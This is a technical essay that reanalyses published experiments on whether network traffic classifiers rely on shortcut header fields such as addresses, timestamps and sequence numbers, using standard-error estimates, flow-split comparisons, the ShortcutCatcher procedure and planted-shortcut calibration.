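One pair of results gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. When ET-BERT received the first 128 bytes of each of the first five packets in a two-way flow, randomising the SNI lowered its accuracy from 0.57 to 0.52. But the server name almost certainly lies beyond the first 128 bytes of its packet, so the two models should have received equivalent inputs. If so, the 5-point difference comes from chance in the random fill or the training, and it is about as large as the average drops for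 session and time fields.

The choice of test connections adds more variation. The researchers used 400 connections from each of the ten CSTNET classes. If a tenth of these formed the test set, then for designs with one input per connection, an accuracy near 0.70 would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points from sampling alone.

The evidence that accuracy fell on average is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell. Across both classifiers and datasets, randomising session fields lowered accuracy in 23 of 24 comparisons, and randomising time fields also lowered it in 23 of 24, with one tie. Chance variation in single runs is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern, but noise in the random fills could, because it would lower accuracy every time.

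## How did the three schemes compare on the same data?

Wickramasinghe and colleagues hid header fields almost entirely with random bytes, so their results can't show whether zeros or differences would have led to other conclusions. Wang and colleagues tried zero padding, relative transformation and random masking on the same six datasets, with the same two classifiers:

| Dataset | What the classifier has to tell apart | Classes used | Flows used |
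|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | Apps, recorded under different network conditions | 20 | 4,443 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | Apps that use TLS 1.3 | 18 | 7,108 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | Activities such as browsing and streaming, with and without a VPN | 13 | 6,124 |
| SurfsharkVPN | Mobile apps behind a commercial VPN | 30 | 1,500 |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Malware and ordinary programs | 20 | 10,000 |
| Ransomware | Kinds of Android ransomware | 10 | 5,000 |

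The comparison used at most 500 flows per class, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The sampling was repeated three times and the accuracies were averaged.

The two classifiers were a decision tree and NetMamba (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Both received the first five packets of each flow, with 80 header bytes and 240 payload bytes per packet, or 1,600 bytes in all. NetMamba reads these bytes in groups of four, and was pretrained by hiding 90% of the groups and having it reconstruct them.

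These are the accuracies in per cent, with NetMamba first and the tree second. "Random" means consistent masking for addresses and ports, and a random start for timestamps and sequence numbers. In the sequence-number rows, the acknowledgment numbers are also hidden.

| Hidden fields | CrossNet | CSTNET | ISCXVPN | Surfshark | USTC | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7 / 89.4 | 98.9 / 97.0 | 88.5 / 91.3 | 96.2 / 96.6 | 98.0 / 98.1 | 39.1 / 38.1 |
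| Addresses and ports, zeros | 92.1 / 87.9 | 97.3 / 95.6 | 83.1 / 85.9 | 94.1 / 95.8 | 96.6 / 96.5 | 28.7 / 27.2 |
| Addresses and ports, random | 91.6 / 85.6 | 98.1 / 95.8 | 78.2 / 83.4 | 91.6 / 94.4 | 97.3 / 96.8 | 25.5 / 25.7 |
| Timestamps, zeros | 93.3 / 88.3 | 98.4 / 96.2 | 87.1 / 87.7 | 95.9 / 94.7 | 98.4 / 98.2 | 40.8 / 35.0 |
| Timestamps, relative | 94.2 / 89.8 | 98.6 / 96.2 | 87.0 / 88.4 | 93.7 / 95.1 | 98.1 / 97.9 | 38.8 / 37.3 |
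| Timestamps, random | 93.9 / 89.2 | 98.4 / 97.3 | 85.6 / 87.5 | 96.4 / 95.3 | 98.3 / 98.0 | 40.4 / 36.4 |
| Sequence numbers, zeros | 93.6 / 89.2 | 98.3 / 96.7 | 88.4 / 91.0 | 85.7 / 95.2 | 98.6 / 98.4 | 41.4 / 38.7 |
| Sequence numbers, relative | 92.5 / 88.6 | 98.0 / 96.9 | 87.9 / 90.3 | 87.0 / 96.2 | 98.3 / 98.1 | 38.8 / 38.0 |
| Sequence numbers, random | 92.5 / 87.9 | 98.8 / 97.1 | 88.9 / 90.1 | 85.3 / 95.5 | 98.5 / 98.0 | 36.3 / 38.9 |

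Wang and colleagues also hid the SNI, window size, checksums and time to live, each with zeros and with random values, bringing the total to 18 occlusions for each classifier on each dataset. The drops, averages and error estimates below are calculated from their published accuracies before rounding. They most likely trained a new model for each occlusion, which would make these retrained drops.

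### How large must a difference be?

Most of the differences in the table are only a point or two, so the first thing to work out is how much accuracy would vary if nothing had changed except the choice of test flows. For a classifier with accuracy p on n test flows, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

SurfsharkVPN has 1,500 flows, so each test set has about 150. With an accuracy of 0.96, the standard error is √(0.96 × 0.04 / 150) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. Averaging over three separate test sets would reduce this to 0.9 points. A drop in accuracy is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is about 1.3 points. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously if it is at least twice its standard error, here 2.6 points.

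The same calculation for NetMamba on the other datasets gives:

| Dataset | Test flows per sample | Standard error of one accuracy | Twice the standard error of a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 444 | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 711 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 612 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| SurfsharkVPN | 150 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Ransomware | 500 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

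These thresholds are rough. If Wang and colleagues used the same test flows for every occlusion, the flows that both models get wrong cancel out, and a smaller difference might be meaningful. But the thresholds also ignore variation from training and the random fill. Yu and colleagues' standard deviation of 3.6 points between NetMamba runs on ISCXVPN would raise the threshold for an average of three runs to about 6 points.

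### Addresses and ports

Hiding addresses and ports lowers accuracy in all 24 comparisons, which makes this the most consistent result in the experiment. The average drops are:

| Classifier | Zeros | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| NetMamba | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Decision tree | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Nineteen of the 24 drops are more than twice their standard error, calculated from each comparison's own accuracies. Three of the five exceptions are on SurfsharkVPN, where addresses shouldn't help much. A VPN sends all of a phone's traffic through its own server, so an observer sees the VPN server's address whichever app is running. This dataset comes from *AppSniffer* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which also tested a classifier called FlowPrint on it. FlowPrint identifies apps by the servers they contact, and it was right only 5% of the time.

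Two datasets account for most of the average drop in accuracy. With zeros, NetMamba's accuracy falls by 10.3 points on Ransomware and 5.3 on ISCXVPN, but by no more than 2.6 on any of the other four. However, Fisher and colleagues' ratio of errors is lowest on Ransomware, at about 1.2, where the error rate rises from 61% to 71%. It is highest on CSTNET, at about 2.4, where the error rate rises from 1.1% to 2.7%, although accuracy drops by only 1.6 points.

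On average, random values lower the classifiers' scores more than zeros do, but on CSTNET and USTC zeros lower both classifiers' scores more. This is possibly because consistent masking still shows each packet's direction, whereas zeros hide it. But the differences on these two datasets are at most 0.8 points and within the sampling error. ISCXVPN is the only dataset where the difference between the two fills is more than twice its standard error, at 4.9 points for NetMamba and 2.5 for the tree. Even a 4.9-point difference would not be unusual if NetMamba varied as much between runs here as it did for Yu and colleagues.

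There is good evidence that hiding addresses and ports lowers accuracy on most of these datasets, but much weaker evidence about which fill lowers it more. Wang and colleagues hid the original checksums only in separate tests, so the measured drops may also be too small if those checksums still revealed address information.

### The SNI

Hiding addresses and ports consistently causes a noticeable loss of accuracy on all six datasets. Hiding the SNI lowers accuracy by an average of 0.4 points with zeros and 0.6 with random values, but raises it in 8 of 24 comparisons. This contradicts Wang and colleagues' statement that hiding the SNI also causes a consistent, noticeable loss on every dataset.

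Accuracy rises on ISCXVPN in all four comparisons. On Ransomware, it rises in both comparisons with random values, by 2.3 points for NetMamba and 1.7 for the tree. None of these rises is clearly larger than the sampling error, so they don't show that removing the SNI helps. Among the datasets where the SNI might identify the app, CrossNet2021 has the clearest drop, with NetMamba losing 3.3 points with random values. It loses 1.8 points with zeros, which is close to the threshold.

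On two of the datasets, the SNI comparisons can serve as a rough control, because there should be little or nothing to hide. CSTNET reportedly leaves out the message that contains the SNI, and its accuracies change by 0.7 points or less. On SurfsharkVPN the apps' own messages are encrypted inside the VPN connection, and Oh and colleagues note that a classifier can't learn server names from their VPN data. The results there are much less stable:

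| SNI on SurfsharkVPN | NetMamba | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Zeros | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random values | 91.4% | 94.2% |

NetMamba's two results differ by 6.4 points, more than four times the standard error from sampling. Either training on this dataset varies a lot from run to run, or the random masking changed something other than an app's server name. Either way, a drop of 4 or 5 points for NetMamba on SurfsharkVPN is poor evidence that the hidden field matters.

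### Relative transformation has no smaller effect

Wang and colleagues also say that relative transformation has relatively minor effects compared with the other two schemes. They applied it only to timestamps and to sequence and acknowledgment numbers, so the fairest comparison uses those fields alone. These are the average drops across the two classifiers and six datasets:

| Field | Zeros | Relative | Random start |
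|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | 1.0 points | 0.9 points | 0.8 points |
| Sequence and acknowledgment numbers | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The three schemes cause nearly the same average drop across both groups of fields, though the drop is slightly larger with relative transformation than with zero padding. The large drops on SurfsharkVPN raise all three averages. Without NetMamba's sequence-number results on that dataset, the averages fall to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7 points.

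Including every field doesn't support the claim either. Zero padding then lowers the score by an average of 1.0 points over 96 comparisons and random masking by 1.5, while relative transformation still lowers it by 1.1. Relative transformation does look mild next to the largest drops in the experiment, but those come from hiding addresses and ports, and Wang and colleagues never applied it to those fields.

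The comparison can still be informative for a single field. On ISCXVPN, the tree's accuracy falls from 91.3% to 87.7% when the timestamps are replaced with zeros, 88.4% when they are made relative and 87.5% when they are given a random start. All three drops are larger than sampling error would explain. Relative transformation and a random start should keep the time between packets, yet the tree is about as accurate with them as with zeros. This suggests the tree was using the absolute clock readings, which all three schemes remove. NetMamba's drops on the same data are smaller, at 1.4, 1.5 and 2.8 points.

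This result doesn't match the AMI scores, which fell least on VPN data and most on malware data. On USTC-TFC2016, one of the malware datasets, hiding timestamps changed accuracy by less than half a point in every comparison.

### Do random values add noise?

Wang and colleagues attribute the larger average loss with random masking to noise added by the random values. Addresses do not test this explanation cleanly, because only the random ones still show direction. Window size, checksums and time to live are better tests, because the researchers drew every random value for these fields independently. Zeros and random values therefore both remove all of the field's own information, so a consistent gap between them must have a cause other than missing information.

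For these fields, the average drop is 0.4 points with zeros and 1.1 with random values. The gap depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Training flows | Extra drop from random values |
|---|---|---|
| SurfsharkVPN | 1,200 | 0.97 points |
| CrossNet2021 | 3,554 | 1.32 |
| Ransomware | 4,000 | 0.80 |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 4,899 | 0.60 |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 5,686 | 0.05 |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 8,000 | 0.09 |

The gap almost disappears on the two datasets with the most training flows. This fits well with Wang and colleagues' explanation that the models overfit the random values, since a chance pattern is less likely to hold across many examples. However, six datasets are too few to be sure, and both classifiers are very accurate on CSTNET and USTC, which leaves less room for noise to reduce performance. If the explanation is right, part of the drop after random masking on a small dataset may have nothing to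 do with the masked field.

### A shared starting point

They conclude that the models partly relied on shortcuts, because accuracy falls under most occlusions on four of the six datasets. On those four (CrossNet, CSTNET, ISCXVPN and SurfsharkVPN), accuracy falls in 130 of 144 comparisons. On the other two, USTC and Ransomware, it falls in 34 of 72 comparisons, rises in 35 and stays the same in 3.

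The 18 drops for one classifier on one dataset aren't independent, because they are all measured from the same original accuracy. If that accuracy is a little high by luck, every occlusion appears to do harm. This may have happened with the tree on SurfsharkVPN, whose accuracy falls under all 18 occlusions, including those of both versions of the SNI, which shouldn't have been helping it. An original accuracy that was low by luck could likewise explain some of the rises on the malware datasets. Repeating the unaltered condition with many more random seeds would improve all 18 comparisons and take little computation.

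A comparison between two fills avoids this problem, because the original accuracy cancels out when you subtract one drop from the other.

### The SurfsharkVPN outlier

Hiding the sequence and acknowledgment numbers has little effect on most datasets, but it costs NetMamba 9 to 11 points on SurfsharkVPN:

| Sequence and acknowledgment numbers | NetMamba's drop | The tree's drop |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.5 points | 1.4 points |
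| Relative | 9.2 | 0.5 |
| Random start | 10.9 | 1.1 |

Each of NetMamba's drops is at least five times its standard error, so the choice of test flows is very unlikely to explain them. The drops are also much larger than the 4.8 points NetMamba lost when random values replaced the SNI.

A loss of information doesn't explain them either. The tree gets between 95% and 96% on the altered data, and Wang and colleagues describe the same input format for both classifiers. So the remaining bytes contain enough information to identify nearly all the flows, but the retrained NetMamba failed to use it.

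The three schemes caused similar drops, even though relative transformation and a random start keep the increments and zero padding doesn't. If NetMamba had relied mainly on the increments, zero padding should have done clearly more harm. It may instead have relied on the original starting values, which all three schemes remove.

That would be odd for ordinary connections, because each should start from an unpredictable number. It would make sense if the VPN connection stayed open while the researchers recorded the same app several times. The sequence numbers would then continue from one recording to the next, and their leading digits would match in the training and test sets. Oh and colleagues ran each app 50 times for 20 seconds and found that with another VPN, TurboVPN, an identifier that should be new for every VPN connection sometimes appeared in several recordings. They don't report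 that Surfshark reused connections, so this explanation is only a possibility.

Timestamps are another clue of this kind in the recordings. Oh and colleagues masked them because they were so similar in the training and test sets that often only the last byte differed. The tree could use sequence numbers when timestamps are hidden, and timestamps when sequence numbers are hidden. This would explain why hiding timestamps lowers the tree's score by less than 2 points under every scheme, even though the dataset's creators considered them a serious problem. Wang and colleagues didn't hide the two together, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

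It is unclear why NetMamba didn't switch to the timestamps too. SurfsharkVPN has only about 40 training flows per app, compared with 178 or more per class in every other dataset. A neural network that found an easy clue in so few examples might not learn a harder one when the easy one is removed. That would explain why the outlier appears only on this dataset.

Pretraining is another possible cause. If Wang and colleagues pretrained NetMamba once, with the sequence numbers intact, the altered values may have disrupted what it had learned. But a random start produces numbers that look normal, and it caused the largest drop of the three. SurfsharkVPN wasn't in the pretraining data, but neither were CrossNet, CSTNET and Ransomware, where nothing similar happened.

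The drops could also come from a few failed training runs. Each accuracy is an average of three runs, so if two were unaffected, the third would have to lose between 28 and 33 points. This is unlikely to happen independently under all three schemes, but a shared cause is conceivable, such as an error in the program that rewrites these fields or a random seed that works poorly with all three schemes. The original NetMamba procedure also keeps the version of the network that does best on the validation flows. SurfsharkVPN has only about 150 of those, or five per app, which makes the choice less reliable.

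Wang and colleagues don't discuss the outlier, and the averages they report aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Publishing the accuracy of each run would show whether a few had failed. A fixed-model test would show whether the original NetMamba had used the starting values. Oh and colleagues released their recordings, so anyone can check whether the sequence numbers continue from one recording of an app to the next.

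## When does a drop reveal a shortcut?

At best, a drop in accuracy shows that a model uses a feature. Whether the feature is a shortcut depends on where people will run the model. Suppose a company records the traffic of one factory, where every controller keeps the same address for years, and trains a classifier to identify the devices. It also trains a second classifier without addresses, and tests both in three places:

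| Test data | With addresses | Without addresses | Effect of hiding addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 95% | 80% | −15 points |
| Same factory, a year later | 94% | 79% | −15 points |
| Another factory, with its own addresses | 30% | 77% | +47 points |

An occlusion test on the original recordings gives a 15-point drop whether the company plans to use the classifier in the first factory or the second. The address is a valid cue in the first factory and becomes a shortcut only if the company moves the classifier to the second.

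Researchers disagree about whether to use such fields. Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise developers to avoid them, and compiled their list of suspect fields from protocol specifications. Wang and colleagues object that such lists rest on assumptions that may not fit a particular dataset. They would allow addresses in a controlled industrial network, or one with a fixed layout, if developers first check how closely the field depends on the environment, whether its link to the label would transfer, and whether it was used to label the data.

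A fixed list takes little effort and is a sensible precaution for a developer who doesn't know where the classifier will run. But the first factory would lose 15 points with no benefit, and the list can't include artefacts nobody has noticed yet. Judging by context avoids both problems, but it requires evidence about the context, which an occlusion test on the original data can't provide.

### Testing where the link is broken

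That evidence comes from labelled data in which the suspected link between the feature and the label no longer holds. Let X′ and Y′ be inputs and labels from such a setting, f the original model, and g a model trained without the feature:

gain from hiding = Acc(g; m(X′), Y′) − Acc(f; X′, Y′)

A positive gain means the feature was misleading the model in the new setting. A fall in f's accuracy between the two settings is weaker evidence of this, because other things change too. In the second factory, even the classifier without addresses lost 3 points of accuracy.

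### Packets and flows

The link between a connection and its label is the easiest to break. Many researchers who classify single packets have assigned packets to the training and test sets at random, so packets from the same flow end up in both. If 80% of packets go to training, a test packet from a three-packet flow has a 96% chance of sharing that flow with at least one training packet. The model can then recognise the connection by its sequence numbers or timestamps, which won't help with the new connections it receives in use. Splitting by flow keeps all packets of a flow in the same set, so the test connections are also new to the model.

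Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, compared the two splits on five published classifiers. One task was to identify 120 websites in the CSTNET data, and another was to identify 16 apps in ISCXVPN. These are the accuracies for single packets, in per cent, after full fine-tuning:

| Classifier | Websites, split by packet | Websites, split by flow | Apps, split by packet | Apps, split by flow |
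|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4 | 28.0 | 96.8 | 82.8 |
| YaTC | 98.2 | 36.6 | 98.5 | 79.1 |
| NetMamba | 97.4 | 40.7 | 98.4 | 80.4 |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0 | 43.7 | 95.6 | 73.1 |
| netFound | 71.0 | 39.9 | 89.6 | 70.4 |

Their summary that accuracy "barely reaches 40%" applies to identifying websites from single packets. On the apps, the same classifiers kept between 70% and 83% accuracy. When netFound received whole flows, it identified the websites with 90.8% accuracy, with the data still split by flow.

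Another difference between the two splits may exaggerate the gap. For the flow split, the researchers cut every class down to the size of the smallest one before training. For the packet split, they used the same simple random division as ET-BERT's developers. In their experiments on whole flows, accuracy rose when they went back to unbalanced training data.

A test of the suspected fields supports the leak as the main cause. The researchers took ET-BERT on the website task and randomised the sequence numbers, acknowledgment numbers and timestamps:

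| Split and treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| By packet, original fields | 97.4% |
| By packet, same model, fields randomised in the test data | 19.5% |
| By packet, new model, fields randomised throughout | 52.2% |
| By flow, original fields | 28.0% |

Here the researchers ran a fixed-model test and a retrained test on the same data. The fixed model dropped 78 points, so it was almost certainly using these fields. The retrained model dropped 45 points, so it could replace only part of what they provided. These drops alone show use, not a shortcut. But the last row shows that the model still does poorly on new connections even with the original fields intact. Together, the two results make a strong case that the fields were a shortcut. They don't show how much each field contributed, because the researchers randomised all three together.

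The retrained model's 52.2% is well above the 28.0% from the flow split. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some leakage remains, although the difference in training data could also explain part of the gap. They saw a similar sign of leakage with a random forest, which identified the website of a single packet with 98.9% accuracy under the packet split and still reached 92.6% without IP addresses.

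### Addresses survive the flow split

Splitting by flow doesn't break every link. A website's server can have the same address in a thousand connections, so the address predicts the label even when the test connections are new. The researchers trained several models with and without IP addresses under the flow split. They scored them by macro-F1, which combines, for each class, how many of its examples the model finds and how often the model is right when it names that class, then averages over the classes:

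| Model | Websites, with addresses | Websites, without | Apps, with addresses | Apps, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 78.0 | 39.4 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
| XGBoost | 82.0 | 41.3 | 82.1 | 73.2 |
| LightGBM | 82.4 | 40.6 | 82.6 | 74.5 |
| Small neural network | 68.8 | 30.5 | 65.1 | 52.5 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 63.7 | 13.0 | 71.0 | 52.5 |

Pcap-Encoder is the researchers' own pretrained model, designed to read packet headers. When they removed the payload instead, its score on the websites barely fell, to 63.6.

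*Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* reports the same effect for whole flows from CSTNET. Keeping addresses, ports and the protocol number raised macro-F1 from 60.0 to 85.2 for ET-BERT and from 74.4 to 92.9 for YaTC. Again, no flow appeared in both the training and test sets. Its authors treat these identifiers as specific to the collection and mask them in their main comparisons.

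These effects are large, but they can't show whether the address is a shortcut, because the training and test flows all came from the same collection, in which the servers kept the same addresses.

### ShortcutCatcher

Zhao, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *ShortcutCatcher*, a later paper from the same group in Turin, use data from a second setting to decide which features to remove. Their procedure needs a training set, a smaller labelled "verification" set from the other setting, and a "check" set from that setting for the final test. It runs as follows:

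1. Train a model on the training set and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
2. Rank the features by their importance to the model on the training data.
3. Take the five highest-ranked features. Remove each one in turn, retrain the model, and measure its accuracy on the verification set.
4. Permanently remove the feature whose removal gives the highest accuracy there.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no features remain, then go back to the model with the highest verification accuracy.
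6. Measure that model's performance on the check set.

The third step is a retrained occlusion test in which the researchers look for features that matter on the original data but whose removal raises accuracy on other data. An ordinary occlusion test checks only whether removing a feature lowers accuracy on the original data. The researchers also tried adding noise to the harmful features and shuffling them, but deleting them worked best.

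They regard a feature as a shortcut if removing it improves verification accuracy. However, the fourth step removes a feature in every round, even when accuracy falls, so removal alone doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. Removing a feature every round does help with correlated features. If three copies of a shortcut exist, removing the first two may not improve accuracy, and a procedure that stopped there would never remove the third.

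They ran it on four datasets, using the header fields of single packets for the websites and of the first five packets for the rest. VPN has six kinds of activity, App-Time has 27 Android apps recorded a month apart, App-Ver has 25 apps in two versions, and TLS-120 has the 120 websites. The verification and check sets always came from later recordings or newer app versions. These are a random forest's macro-F1 scores on the check set, before and after the procedure:

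| Dataset | Later data, training data divided at random | Later data, training data divided by time | Later data with altered addresses and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | 11.0 → 43.7 | 22.7 → 40.1 | 11.4 → 36.4 |
| App-Time | 55.8 → 59.3 | 54.7 → 58.9 | 17.3 → 26.5 |
| App-Ver | 60.1 → 61.2 | 58.7 → 58.9 | 16.6 → 28.5 |
| TLS-120 | 69.2 → 69.2 | 59.4 → 59.4 | 9.5 → 20.5 |

(The first two columns differ in how the researchers divided the training data to tune and test the model.)

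TLS-120 parallels the factory example, but with real traffic. In the second column, the forest scored 61.4 on test data from the training period and 59.4 on later data from the same network. Removing features brought no improvement, so the addresses were still good evidence. When the researchers replaced the addresses and shifted the timestamps, the same forest scored 9.5, and removing features more than doubled that score. They attribute the drop to addresses that the forest had memorised.

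On the VPN data with altered addresses, the first 13 features the procedure removed were all timestamps or parts of addresses. On App-Time, three TCP checksums were among the first five. The researchers traced this to checksum offloading, in which a computer leaves the checksum for its network card to fill in. The recording program had captured the packets before the card did this, so all packets in a flow carried the same number, which identified the flow. The apps had also been recorded one after another, so the range of flow identifiers and timestamps indicated which app it was. A tester with a standard list might well have hidden the checksum, but probably would not have learned that the recordings were faulty.

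The gains aren't universal. With altered addresses and timestamps, a small neural network scored 21.2 on VPN before the procedure and 21.1 after it, while TabICL, a larger pretrained model for tables, went from 4.9 to 26.5. Even the best scores in the last column are low, and the researchers argue that they reflect the task's real difficulty once the shortcuts are gone.

### The altered second setting

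The second network in the last column of the table is simulated, a weakness that Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They had no recordings from a real one, so they edited the later data. They replaced each IP address with a random one beginning with 128.66, keeping the same replacement wherever that address appeared, added a random offset to each flow's timestamps, and recomputed the checksums.

The researchers therefore decided in advance which links to break, and then used the procedure to detect those same breaks. Every replacement address starts with the same two numbers, so the first half of an address couldn't have helped on the verification set, regardless of the real network. The researchers call this "some circularity". Their best counterexample is the checksum fault, which they hadn't known about, but even there the checksums stopped working as identifiers because the editing had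 recomputed them.

The first two columns avoid the problem because the later data are unedited. In those columns, the procedure produced a large gain only on VPN, where the score roughly quadrupled in the first column. On the other three datasets, the score rose by 0 to 4.2 points. The VPN result is also the least precise, with 60 flows for verification and 240 for the final check.

Small verification sets are risky because the procedure always picks the best of five results. Suppose five removals have no real effect, but each changes whether the model is right on 10% of the 60 flows, half for the better and half for the worse on average. The measured gain would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the best of five independent gains would average nearly 5 points by luck alone. This is why the separate check set matters. On App-Ver, the researchers drew smaller verification sets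 at random and repeated the procedure five times. The final score averaged 31.2 with 100 flows (standard deviation 6.6) and 28.6 with 200 flows (standard deviation 2.3).

A second setting can also be too similar to the first. If both factories bought their controllers from a supplier that ships them with the same addresses, a classifier that relies on those addresses will pass the test and then fail in a third factory with different addresses. The researchers suggest using several verification sets, one for each kind of place where the classifier may run, and say that the field lacks datasets with natural variation in time and place. Ideally, different people would record the same apps on different networks, months apart. Editing a field is still useful when no such recordings exist, but it only shows what would happen if that field changed.

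### Comparing the distributions

BiasSeeker includes a cheaper check that needs two settings but no classifier. It compares a field's distribution in setting A with its distribution in setting B, one class at a time, and averages the Kullback–Leibler divergences:

average divergence = (1/|C|) Σ KL(P_A(field given class y) ‖ P_B(field given class y))

where C is the set of classes. Between the fast and slow networks described earlier, the divergence was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for TCP length. To give these numbers a scale, two normal distributions of equal width have a divergence of 2.36 when their means lie about 2.2 standard deviations apart, and 0.06 when they lie about 0.35 apart. (This assumes natural logarithms, and real window sizes don't follow a normal distribution.)

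The large shift is a good reason to suspect window size, but a field's values can shift without breaking its link to the label. Suppose the slow network lowers every app's window size by 20,000. The divergence will be large, and a model that learned fixed thresholds will fail. But the differences between the apps stay the same, and a model trained on both networks could use them.

The opposite can also happen if the tester pools the classes. Suppose a chat app has a window of 20,000 and a video app has one of 60,000, the two apps are equally common, and their values swap in the second network. The pooled distribution is unchanged, so the divergence is zero, but a model that relies on window size now gets every flow wrong. Computing the divergence for each class and then averaging would detect the swap. Wang and colleagues define the check that way, but they describe the window-size result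 only as a comparison of the field's distribution in the two datasets, so they may have pooled the apps.

A low divergence applies only to the change the tester examined. For example, packet length passes this check but would fail it if the traffic moved to quantum-safe key exchange.

The check works best as a filter. If a field shifts a lot and occluding it causes a large accuracy drop, it is worth running the more demanding test of training models with and without the field and comparing them in the second setting.

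### Planted shortcuts

A tester can find out how often an occlusion test gives the right answer by planting a shortcut in the data, training a model on the altered data, and checking whether the test detects the shortcut.

Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, planted a shortcut in small photographs of dogs, ships and cars. They put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some training photographs of dogs, and varied the share of dogs with the square in 17 steps from 0 to 100%. At each step they trained the same small network from scratch, then tested it on dogs without the square and ships with it.

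As the share of training dogs with the square rose, accuracy fell on both the ships and the dogs without the square. It fell early for the ships, which the network increasingly classified as dogs. The network could still recognise dogs without the square until nearly all the training dogs had one.

Their own method traces a prediction back to regions of the training images, so this wasn't a test of occlusion. But the network could still recognise a dog without the square at most steps, so an occlusion test would have found only a small drop, even though the square was already strong enough to make the network classify ships as dogs. Adding the suspect feature to examples of another class was the more sensitive test. In traffic, the equivalent is to write the chat app's server address into the video app's flows, which shuffling does for some flows by chance.

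In another experiment, the sheep in the training set had a red square on them, but the test images had no square. When the network mistook a test sheep for a cow, a standard attribution method highlighted mainly the sheep. It couldn't highlight the square because the square wasn't in the image. An occlusion test has the same limit, since hiding a feature that the test data don't contain changes nothing.

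To calibrate an occlusion test, a tester would need many such models and two rates:

- The detection rate is the share of models using the planted shortcut for which the test raises an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of models not using it for which the test raises an alarm anyway.

A model may not use a planted shortcut, so the tester needs an independent check, such as the ships with squares. If a model still recognises those ships, it probably ignores the square, in which case a test that finds no reliance is right. Bacha and George don't report either rate, because they weren't evaluating a pass-or-fail test.

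Suppose a tester trains 20 models that use a planted shortcut and 20 that don't, and flags any drop above 5 points. The test flags 17 of the first 20 and 3 of the others, for a detection rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. With only 20 models in each group, both rates have a standard error of about 8 points. The tester then applies the same rule to 12 header fields in a new classifier that uses two of them. On average, the test will flag 1.7 of those two and 1.5 of the other ten, so nearly half of the flags will be false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real cases.

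The planted feature should resemble the suspected one, or the rates won't apply to it. For example, the urgent pointer in a TCP header is nearly always zero. If the tester plants a marker there, zero padding restores the normal value, so the test will look better than it would on window size, where zero is unusual. Relative transformation should remove a marker in the leading digits of the sequence numbers, so a marker there would test it fairly. A marker in the increments should survive the transformation, so if accuracy drops anyway, something other than the loss of the marker is responsible.

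These rates measure how well the test detects whether a classifier uses a feature. To test whether a procedure can also recognise when that use is harmful, the tester could plant two markers for the same app and keep only one of them in the data from the second setting. A procedure like ShortcutCatcher should then remove the marker that disappears and keep the one that still predicts the label.
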